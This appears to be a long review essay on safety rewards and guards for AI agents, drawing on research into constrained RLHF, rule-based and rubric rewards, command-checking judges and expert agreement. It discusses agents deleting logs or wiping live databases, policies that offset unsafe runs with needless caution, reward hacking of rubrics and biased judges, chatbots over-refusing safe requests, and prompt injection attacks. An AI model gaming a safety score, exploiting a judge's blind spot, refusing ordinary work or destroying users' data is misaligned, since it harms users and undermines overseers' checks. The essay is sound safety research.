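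A limit on the average still doesn't make plan B the best choice. Suppose the safety scores are turned into costs by reversing their signs, so that A costs 1, B costs 0 and C costs −0.5, and the average cost must be at most 0. An agent could delete all the logs in a third of its runs and ask the user in the rest. Its average cost would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0, which meets the limit. Its average task reward would be about 2.33, while an agent that always chose B would earn 2. The best policy under the limit is therefore to ask the user needlessly in two thirds of runs and delete the logs in the other third.

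*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The researchers started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) applied the same kind of limit without reinforcement learning. The version the researchers considered best had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit, with a spread of ±16.70. If its costs followed a bell curve, almost half of its replies would be on the unsafe side of the limit.

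For agents, rare disasters are the bigger worry. Suppose an agent does 10,000 runs a day and wipes a live database in one of every thousand, or about ten a day. If a cost model scores each wipe at 10 and every other run at −1, the average cost is about −0.99, well below the limit of 0. A wipe would have to score more than 999 to push the average over the limit, and nothing in the cost model's training would produce such a number, because experts can only mark the wipe as unsafe and as worse than the alternative.

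Peng and colleagues changed the penalty to count only costs above zero, so that safe runs can't make up for unsafe ones. In the disk-space example, the agent that mixes A and C has an average penalty of 1/3, and an agent that always chooses B has a penalty of 0. In their experiments, this version reduced the number of unsafe replies from the model that had already met the average limit. It would help less in the database example, because training can only penalise accidents that occur in the training runs. A batch of 64 runs has about a 6% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand accident.

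### Stricter limits

A measured average can also fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then tests it on prompts it has not seen. From the test results, it calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

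upper bound = mean + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. For 90% confidence and many test prompts, t is about 1.28. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Liu and colleagues reported a mean of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. With 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound is −0.58 + 1.28 × 0.53 ≈ 0.10, so the model fails a limit of 0. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.58 + 1.28 × 0.26 ≈ −0.24, and the same model passes, even if almost half of its replies are unsafe. The test accounts for sampling error in the average, but it doesn't make the average a better measure of safety.

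In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large separate test set. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, the 10% failure rate that the researchers had set as acceptable. They also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. Models from HC-RLHF met all five, while models from Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

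The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels. The zero point on its scale is therefore arbitrary, and a model that meets a limit of 0 may not meet anyone's standard of safety.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a requirement that the trained policy be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. This stops training from making disasters more common in exchange for improvements elsewhere. The method produced less harmful replies than methods based on the average and stayed competitive in helpfulness. But the standard is relative, so if the reference policy wipes a database in one run out of a thousand, the trained policy is allowed to do so just as often.

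Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the adjustable weight because it can make training unstable. They use a penalty with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, a weight of that maximum divided by ε guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, the weight would be 100. This guarantee also covers only the average, as the researchers acknowledge, so the agent that wipes databases would pass. When they set the weight to 30 in an experiment, every reply landed on the safe side but the replies became much less helpful, so the developer still has to choose a weight that balances safety and helpfulness.

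Their other change is to train the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. They argue that comparisons can push a safe reply's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, just because another reply is even safer. Five replies give ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their worked example the comparisons outweigh the labels and a safe reply gets a cost of about +0.1. However, the example counts each label once, while the loss in *Safe RLHF* counts the labels again for every pair. With equal numbers of labels and comparisons, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still safe.

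The practical evidence is stronger. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* scored a reply as unsafe when it told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned lockpicks. It marked only 94 of 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF chatbot as safe. The new cost model marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed with it on 714 of those. A cost model that penalises alarming words regardless of context could block a security agent from reading a file called `exploit_report.txt`.

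Pandit and colleagues also tested both chatbots on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones. Their chatbot gave safe answers to 106 of them and the Safe RLHF chatbot to 22. But they judged the answers with the cost model they had used to train their own chatbot, which gives that chatbot an advantage. When people compared the two chatbots' replies to 1,172 prompts, the new one won 59% of the time on harmlessness, counting ties as half.

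A developer can also enforce a limit after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates a reply. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed TAS, a system that gives an agent a single risk budget for a whole run of many steps. Before each step, TAS samples several possible outputs, assigns each a cost and averages only the worst, with more weight on the highest costs. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After a few failed attempts, it ends the run.

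For example, suppose the budget is 20 and earlier steps have used 8. TAS samples 100 outputs for the next command, of which 97 have a cost of 0 and 3 have a cost of 50. The overall average is 1.5, well within the remaining 12, but the worst five average 30, so TAS rejects the command. The shared budget also helps with plans whose steps each look acceptable alone, because small risks add up.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS against attackers who try to plant instructions in an agent's input. Averaged over four models, the attackers' success rate fell from 77% to 45% when the instructions were in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% when they were in material that the agent read. Performance on ordinary tasks did not suffer. When the researchers replaced the tail measure with a plain average, the success rate of attacks through the user's request on GPT-5.2 rose from 48% to 78%. This suggests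 that limiting the tail helps, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The 78% is higher than the 70% that attackers achieved with no defence, and averaging alone can't easily explain that.

Accidents may also be rarer than attacks, and a limit on the worst 5% of outputs can still miss them. If one output in a thousand has a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of zero, the average cost of the worst 5% is only 1. A sample of 100 outputs would usually contain no accident. To catch a one-in-a-thousand deletion, a developer would have to examine a much smaller fraction of the worst outputs and draw thousands of samples for each command, or use a cost model that detects the danger from the command itself.

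### Errors in the cost model

All these methods enforce the limit on an estimated cost, and the estimate can be wrong. In the last round of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model put about 14% of test replies on the wrong side of zero. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, 72 of the 786 replies that their cost model accepted (about one in eleven) were unsafe according to human reviewers. TAS combines hand-written rules with a language model's judgement, and both can miss things.

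Pan and colleagues report that TAS still works when its scorer gets 10% of cases wrong. Errors that always affect the same command are more dangerous. Suppose the experts' examples of destructive deletion all used `rm`, and the cost model gives −5 to a `find` command that deletes the same files. Every run with that command then lowers the average cost and makes the model more likely to pass a held-out test. The command never appears in the high-cost tail because the cost model scores it as one of the safest. Training may even favour it, since it frees up disk space at no apparent risk. A stricter limit would not help either. Dai and colleagues lowered theirs to −3 in later rounds, and a command scored at −5 would still pass.

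## The case against training on a learned safety score

When a cost model scores a destructive command as safe, the developer may not be able to find out why, because the reason is spread over billions of weights. An engineer who reads the written rule "delete only logs older than 90 days" can see that it doesn't cover a disk shared with other machines, and can add a line. To correct a learned score, the developer has to collect new comparisons, retrain the model and test it again, and the model may still learn the wrong pattern from the comparisons.

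Critics also object that a safety reward model only predicts what experts would think of a run, whereas a program can check facts directly, such as whether the logs are still on the disk. The program may check the wrong thing, but a model's predictions add further errors, and reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards any error that raises its reward. Some critics would therefore reward agents for following written rules or for outcomes that a program can check. Others would keep a learned judge but use it only to check commands before they run.

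### Rewards built from written rules

OpenAI has used rewards based on written rules since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues describe the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) and test it on a chatbot that receives both harmful and harmless requests. They argue that human labels are expensive, go out of date when the safety policy changes, and reflect annotators' habits where the instructions are incomplete. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

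The researchers start from a written policy that sets out which requests the chatbot should refuse and how. They split the policy into propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank replies by which propositions are true of them. For example, if the chatbot should refuse a request, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

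During training, a second language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition about each reply. The reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability the grader assigns to "yes" for proposition i, and wᵢ is that proposition's weight. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model that the researchers fitted to comparisons of helpfulness alone.

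To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They knew which kind of reply they had asked for, so the rules supplied the ranking and nobody had to label it. For each pair in which reply a ranks above reply b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward. The penalty disappears once the better reply leads by at least 1 point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes. The researchers labelled just 518 replies by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

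The disk-space example shows the effect of this fitting step. Plan A deletes all the logs and earns 7 for the task, plan B deletes only the expired ones and earns 2, and plan C asks the user and earns 0. Suppose the company's rules rank B above C and C above A, and the only proposition is "destroys logs that the company must keep", which is true only of A. If the proposition has a weight of zero, the penalty is 6 for the pair B and A, 8 for C and A, and 0 for B and C. A weight of −8 lowers A's total to −1 and reduces all three penalties to 0.

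Plan B now scores highest, which no weight on the experts' safety score could achieve, because the rules rank the plans on overall merit. But the weight works only for servers like the one used to fit it. On a server with ten times as much data, plan A would score 70 − 8 = 62 and plan B only 20, so plan A's gain would again outweigh its penalty.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large chatbot. Members of their team judged the replies without seeing which version had written each one.

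| Training data | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, a kind of average that drops sharply if either is low. The rule-based version scored 97.1 and the version trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. The rule-based version scored higher only because it refused fewer safe requests. It produced disallowed content in nearly 3% of its replies in this test, while the human-labelled version produced none. A chatbot with no safety training also scored higher than the human-labelled version. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which makes little sense for an agent that could wipe a database.

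The researchers' first attempt to use the human labels is better evidence for their case. It produced a chatbot that refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the labelled examples for safe requests included a refusal that annotators ranked low, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. These examples made up just 1% of its data. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before they could train the version in the table. Security experts' comparisons could have a similar gap. If few pairs show asking the user as the worse choice, the agent might learn to ask about everything.

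Rule-based rewards still depend on a language model's judgement, although each question it answers is narrow. The largest grader agreed with the hand-made labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Mu and colleagues limit the method to behaviour that developers can split into explicit, easily judged propositions. "Contains an apology" is a much better example of such a proposition than "deletes a folder that somebody still needs".

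### Scoring an agent's run against a rubric

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies written criteria to agents that use tools. Its reward scores a whole run on four things: which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, what it told the user and how helpful it was. For each task, GPT-5.1 writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria under these four headings. A criterion might require the agent to search for a file before deleting it, or forbid payments above a set amount. Ordinary code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges.

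The score for each heading is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria that the agent met. It therefore runs from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores, with weights that depend on the type of task. For legitimate requests in a risky area, which the researchers call sensitive, it is

reward = (2.5 × tools + 2 × inputs + 1.5 × response + 2.5 × helpfulness) / 8.5

An agent that meets every criterion scores 1. One that fails every criterion on tools but meets the rest scores (−2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5, or about 0.41. An agent that is perfectly safe but fails every criterion on helpfulness also scores about 0.41. The rubric can mark some criteria as strict, so that breaking one gives the whole heading a penalty score. Good scores under the other headings can still offset that penalty, although having separate criteria makes the trade-off visible.

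Loye and colleagues trained agents on 2,353 invented tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 harmless. An agent attempted each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. They compared this with four other approaches. The first rewarded the agent by a simple rule, such as refusing harmful requests without calling any tool. The second used a guard model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, and gave a reward of 1 for a safe verdict and −1 for an unsafe one. The third trained the agent to copy safe runs. The fourth turned the rubric's scores into preference pairs and trained the agent directly on those.

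| Training method | Risk, Qwen3-8B | Utility, Qwen3-8B | Risk, Qwen3-14B | Utility, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| Copying safe runs | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

Risk is the average over four safety tests, and utility measures how accurately the model calls functions. Training on preference pairs lowered the smaller model's risk to 37.6 but cut its utility to 60.7, and it left the larger model almost unable to call tools. The simple rule and the guard model each left a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, almost unable to call tools too. The rubric lowered that model's risk from 37.1 to 28.2 and slightly raised its utility.

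The guard model is the closest of these to a learned safety score, and the rubric beat it by about 10 points on the smaller Qwen model and 3 on the larger. The comparison favours the rubric, though, because the guard only labelled runs safe or unsafe and didn't show which of two bad runs was worse. A reward model fitted to experts' comparisons would give graded scores and might do better.

The results also provide little evidence about accidental deletions, because much of the testing involved malicious requests or instructions planted by an attacker. The most relevant evidence is a single example in which a user asks the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most agents trained by the other methods deleted files, but the one trained on the rubric asked for confirmation. Training runs had at most four turns, far fewer than many jobs on a real server need.

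Readable criteria can still be wrong. When people revised GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 tasks, they generally made them stricter, mainly because the originals were too permissive or too vague. But the reviewers could see which criteria needed changing, which nobody can do with a neural network's score.

### Rewarding outcomes that a program can check

OpenAI used a simpler reward than a learned safety score when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex. It had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits mid-task. So during reinforcement learning, it had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. A program can check this by comparing the files before and after, without predicting anyone's opinion.

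OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the failure rate halved from 24% to 12%. As thezvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the remaining 12% is still a reason for caution. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the agent to ask about conflicting edits before continuing.

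The same card includes a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long run while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.2-Codex preserved the user's work in 18% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 8%, so the improvement on the first test did not carry over. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 on this task specifically, and the figure rose to 53%. A checkable reward can teach the behaviour it checks, but the developer may need another one for the next situation, whereas a score learned from experts' judgements of carefulness is supposed to cover both.

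Written rules can also guide an agent while it runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy, supplied in its instructions, on when to ask for confirmation, instead of training in one fixed policy as it had before. OpenAI can update the supplied policy quickly, and developers can adapt it to their own products. In tests of computer use, the model asked for confirmation as reliably as its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and scored 1.00 for financial transactions. If a company decided that deleting backups needed approval, it could add a sentence to the policy without collecting new labels.

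The best evidence on rewards in security comes from simulated networks. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend a network by scanning it, restoring compromised machines and placing decoys. Researchers in this field usually write dense rewards, which give feedback at nearly every step and combine penalties for many states and actions. Bates and colleagues compared these with sparse rewards, given only when a simple condition holds, such as every machine being secure.

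The study tested each reward in 25 training runs for every combination of network size (2 to 50 machines) and turn order (whether the attacker or the defender acts first). To make the comparison fair, it counted compromised machines instead of comparing reward scores. The count included machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step.

| Reward at each step | Average number of compromised machines |
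|---|---|
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if none is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus action penalties | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 |

Agents that earned a point for a clean network did much better than those with dense rewards, and their worst 5% of results were also better. This supports the critics, because a learned safety score, like a dense reward, gives partial credit for steps such as listing files. However, subtracting a point for each compromised machine did no better than the more elaborate reward, even though it involves no human judgement about which actions are good. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how easily an agent learns from each signal. The study also doesn't test a score learned from experts, because engineers wrote the formulas for its dense rewards.

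The result is less clear on a more realistic network of 13 machines. The sparse reward for a clean network again gave the lowest average, at 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for the standard dense reward. But in the worst 5% of results, the sparse reward averaged 3.11 compromised machines and the dense reward 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode under the sparse reward and 0.03 times under the dense one, although under the sparse reward it gained high-level access to other important machines far less often. A company that cares most about that one server might well prefer the agent trained on the dense reward.

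Penalising only total defeat worked worst. As the agent improves, it incurs the penalty less often and has less to learn from. A reward that penalises a coding agent only after it wipes a database would have the same weakness. Bates and colleagues attribute the success of their best rewards partly to each simulation starting with a secure network, which lets the agent earn points from the beginning. Many server jobs have no such starting point, such as moving a database, where the agent has achieved nothing until it finishes.

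### Checking commands without training on the score

A developer can also use the learned judge outside the reward, to check each command before it runs and block or flag the dangerous ones. The agent isn't trained on the judge's score, so it doesn't learn to produce commands that the judge gets wrong. The error rates measured in testing should therefore hold in use if the tasks are similar. Some of this protection is lost if the system generates several commands and runs the one with the best score, because this also favours commands that the judge scores too favourably.

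In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built TS-Guard, a judge that rates each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. It also assesses whether the user's request is harmful and whether the action seems to follow an attacker's planted instructions. They tested it on three sets of recorded runs, counting controversial calls as unsafe, and it missed about 3%, 6% and 11% of the unsafe calls. Their accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 4% and 7% of the safe calls in two of the sets. In the third, drawn from a test of malicious requests, it flagged 95 of the 206 safe calls.

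A guard's effect also depends on how the system responds to its warnings. With a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, 56% of attacks succeeded without a guard, and the agent completed 27% of user tasks. When TS-Guard's warnings stopped the run, only about 1% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 21%. When the system instead gave the agent TS-Guard's explanation and let it continue, attacks still succeeded only about 1% of the time, and the agent completed 43% of its tasks.

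Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a smaller judge on pairs of runs that are identical up to a risky step. In one run the agent takes the unsafe action, and in the other it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. They added harmless runs with the same tools so that the judge would not treat a tool as dangerous in itself. During training, they gave more weight to safe or unsafe actions, depending on which the judge was getting wrong more often.

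StepGuard correctly classified 78.4% of safe actions and 86.4% of unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues retested TS-Guard and found that it correctly classified 94.4% of safe actions and 74.7% of unsafe ones. Neither judge is clearly better, since StepGuard catches more unsafe actions and TS-Guard raises fewer false alarms.

These rates would be impractical on a busy server. Suppose agents run 10,000 commands a day and 10 are unsafe. At StepGuard's rates, the judge would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 2,160 safe commands. Everyday use should produce fewer false alarms, because researchers choose test cases that are hard to classify. When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to guard a working agent on AgentDojo and a similar test, successful attacks fell by 77.3% and the agent's task completion rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On a test of malicious requests, however,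 the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

A safety reward model fitted to security experts' comparisons could serve the same purpose, although neither study used such comparisons. The experts would also have to label some commands as safe or unsafe to set the cut-off for blocking.

### The reply from supporters of a learned reward

Supporters of training can point to the deletions of July 2026, where the most common pattern involved an agent running without automatic review. Careful habits learned in training stay with the model even when users turn review off. Training could also make the agent less likely to propose bad commands, whereas a judge only blocks them.

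They can also argue that written rules miss context. In the Lemos case, a rule that allowed destructive tests only on the project's designated test database would have let the command through, because the settings mistakenly pointed to the live database. An expert who saw the database's address might have noticed the mistake. An engineer could add a rule about live addresses, but would first have to lose data or foresee the accident. In its account of rule-based rewards, OpenAI recommends combining them with human feedback for qualities that are hard to put into rules.

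Rewarding outcomes has a different weakness, which is that harm may appear long after training has assigned the reward. Suppose an agent makes a database reachable from the internet so that a test will pass. The test passes, every file is intact, and nothing goes wrong until an attacker finds the database months later. A security expert would object on seeing the command. OpenAI could check whether GPT-5.3-Codex had preserved the simulated user's edits because it knew which edits to look for, but nobody can list in advance everything on a real machine that an agent should leave alone.

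Critics could reply that a rubric can cover such cases if a language model applies it, but then the reward is once again a model's opinion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The score from a judge, or from a safety reward model fitted to experts' choices, is the sum of the true reward, bias and random noise. The noise tends to cancel out over many runs, but the bias consistently favours certain features, such as length, so training can increase it. Suppose a careful run has a true reward of 1.0 and no bias, while a worse run has a true reward of 0.6 and a bias of 0.7. Ignoring noise, the worse run scores 1.3 and the careful one 1.0, so training favours the worse run.

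Researchers have seen this with rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which models learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, although rubrics are widely used, little research has tested how well they hold up under training. To detect the problem, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge to grade the same answers and tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. Even Loye and colleagues, who check nearly all their criteria with ordinary code, had to add a penalty to block a shortcut to a good safety score.

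This reply is strongest against rubrics that rely on an AI grader. It is weaker against a reward like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, because a program that compares two versions of a file does not give higher scores to longer answers or reassuring explanations. However, such a reward covers only the files the program compares.

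## Whether the judgements are reliable, and whether experts are needed

The case for a learned safety score depends on security experts mostly picking the same plan when shown the same two. A developer can average out occasional slips by collecting more comparisons. But if the experts disagree about what is safe, the score will favour whichever view was more common among those the developer hired, and training will push the agent towards that view.

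No published study has asked security experts to compare command sequences, so the closest evidence on how much they agree comes from experts doing other tasks, such as rating software flaws, sorting alerts and ranking plans for a simulated attack.

### How far experts agree

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use the system professionally and had each rate four flaws. Even for very common types of flaw, their answers were inconsistent on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs another person to do something, and whether the damage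 can spread to other components.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity from before. If changing a single rating was enough to be counted, roughly one rating in four changed. That is less alarming than the 68% figure, but it is still a lot of inconsistency.

Experience made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy depended more on which questions a rating involved than on the evaluator's years of work or knowledge of the official guidance, which 30% of evaluators had never read. Some training does seem to help. Wunder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which computer science students rated flaws less accurately than security students and experts, although scores also varied widely within both of those groups.

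Part of the inconsistency came from missing context. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced users, one respondent could not decide what privileges an attacker would need because they did not know the software. An expert comparing two command sequences would see the machine's state and each command's output, which should remove some of this uncertainty.

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) found much worse agreement among analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. Three analysts each marked the same 2,000 security alerts to escalate, to dismiss or as needing more information. They escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of the alerts. Their average Cohen's kappa was −0.021, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

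About half of the alerts were real threats, according to the company's earlier verdicts. The analyst who escalated the most alerts caught nearly all of these threats. The analyst who escalated the fewest caught 4.8% of them, and only 13.9% of that analyst's escalations were real threats, compared with about 50% for alerts picked at random. Someone who does that much worse than chance is probably following a consistent rule that conflicts with the company's, rather than being careless.

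The analysts worked in sessions of about 45 minutes. If each covered the 2,000 alerts in one session, they had little more than a second per alert and must have judged many in batches. Agreement was higher on two queues of alerts that software had preselected, with kappas of 0.588 and 0.422. So the study is good evidence that security analysts can disagree badly under ordinary working conditions, but an expert with five minutes for each pair of plans should do better.

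*Pen-Strategist* (Ginige, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Twelve security experts ranked three strategies, each from a different language model, for the next stage of an attack. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.6. It was 0.85 among rankings that the experts felt very confident about.

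These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The researchers divided 15 scenarios into three sets and gave each expert one set, so about four people would have ranked the strategies for each scenario. Four people who rank at random average a W of 0.25. Dropping the less confident answers leaves fewer people per scenario, which raises W by itself, since two people who rank at random average 0.5. GPT-5's strategies also did much worse than the other two models', so the experts may have agreed mainly on which strategy was worst. They judged whether a strategy was logical and suited the task, without considering its safety.

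Experts can also disagree about safety for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI replies about mental health on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists rated the same reply differently because each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy. Security experts may well be divided in similar ways. An expert who has spent years recovering lost data might favour a plan that keeps every log, while one who has dealt with leaks might prefer to delete old logs full of personal details.

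### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which most people failed to block a dangerous command. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, used the company's coding agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier let through.

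The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default in its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the effect is large, and it is consistent with the company's data from ordinary use, where people approve 97% of requests.

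The experiment leaves open whether experts can tell a dangerous command from a safe one. The testers were trying to finish a coding job, almost everything they had approved before was harmless, and they had no data of their own to lose. An expert who compares two plans has no other job to do and can't approve both. To choose, the expert has to look for a difference, which often points to the risk, as when one plan deletes logs that the other keeps. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that they look at plans more carefully, although many of the plan rejections are probably about design rather than danger.

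Fatigue could still affect the comparisons, because judging 500 pairs is also repetitive. A developer could plant pairs with known answers, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and discard the sessions in which an expert gets them wrong.

### What disagreement does to the score

Suppose ten experts compare two plans for moving a live database. One stops the service for an hour and copies everything, and the other copies the data while the service keeps running. Six experts prefer the first plan and four prefer the second, all with complete confidence. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this 60/40 split into a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points, which puts the first plan slightly ahead, a view none of the experts holds. The same split, and so the same gap, could have come from ten experts who found the plans almost equal and more or less guessed.

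Training can turn this small gap into a strong preference. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent initially chooses the two plans equally often, both plans do the task equally well, the safety score has a weight of 1, and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.4 then makes the first plan e^4 ≈ 55 times as likely as the second. The agent chooses it 98% of the time, although four in ten experts think it is the wrong choice.

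Random mistakes instead limit how large the reward gap can get. If every expert prefers plan B to plan A but 20% of them choose A by accident, perhaps after misreading a script, only 80% of the recorded answers favour B. The gap then can't settle above ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4, however bad plan A is. An error rate of 20% is realistic, because two people who each make random errors that often will agree on 68% of pairs, and the crowdworkers in the *Safe RLHF* study agreed 66.5% of the time when they compared chat replies for safety.

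| Gap without errors | Experts who prefer the safer plan | Recorded answers for it, with 20% errors | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

Errors in the judgements preserve the order of the safety scores but shrink the largest gaps most. This matters when the safety score is weighed against a reward for the task. In the earlier disk-space example, plan A scored 5 points more than plan B on the task because it freed more space. If the safety gap between them is 5, any λ above 1 puts B ahead. If errors have reduced the gap to 1.36, λ has to be above about 3.7.

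A developer can raise the cap by asking several experts about each pair and recording the majority's answer. If each expert errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time, which raises the cap from 1.4 to about 2.8. But recording only the majority's answer would also turn the database comparison into a clear win for stopping the service and discard the answers of the four experts who disagreed. Developers need to keep the individual answers so that they can tell mistakes from real differences of opinion.

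Random errors also make comparisons less informative. When two plans are close in safety, an error rate of 20% requires about 1/(1 − 2 × 0.2)² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons to be equally sure which is safer. With enough data, reward models can cope with a lot of noise. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, and the scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that more comparisons would make the trend cleaner, but developers are unlikely to get even 300,000 from security experts.

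*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness in reward models for chatbots. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on the safety questions stayed above 74% in every condition except the one with completely random labels.

Accuracy can hide some of the damage, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of chatbot comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. Swapping 16% of the labels for one model, and 33% for another, halved the average gap in score between the better and the worse reply. The scores also came to depend more on length. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no preference to learn, longer replies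 tended to score higher. A model trained on careless comparisons of commands might likewise reward long scripts.

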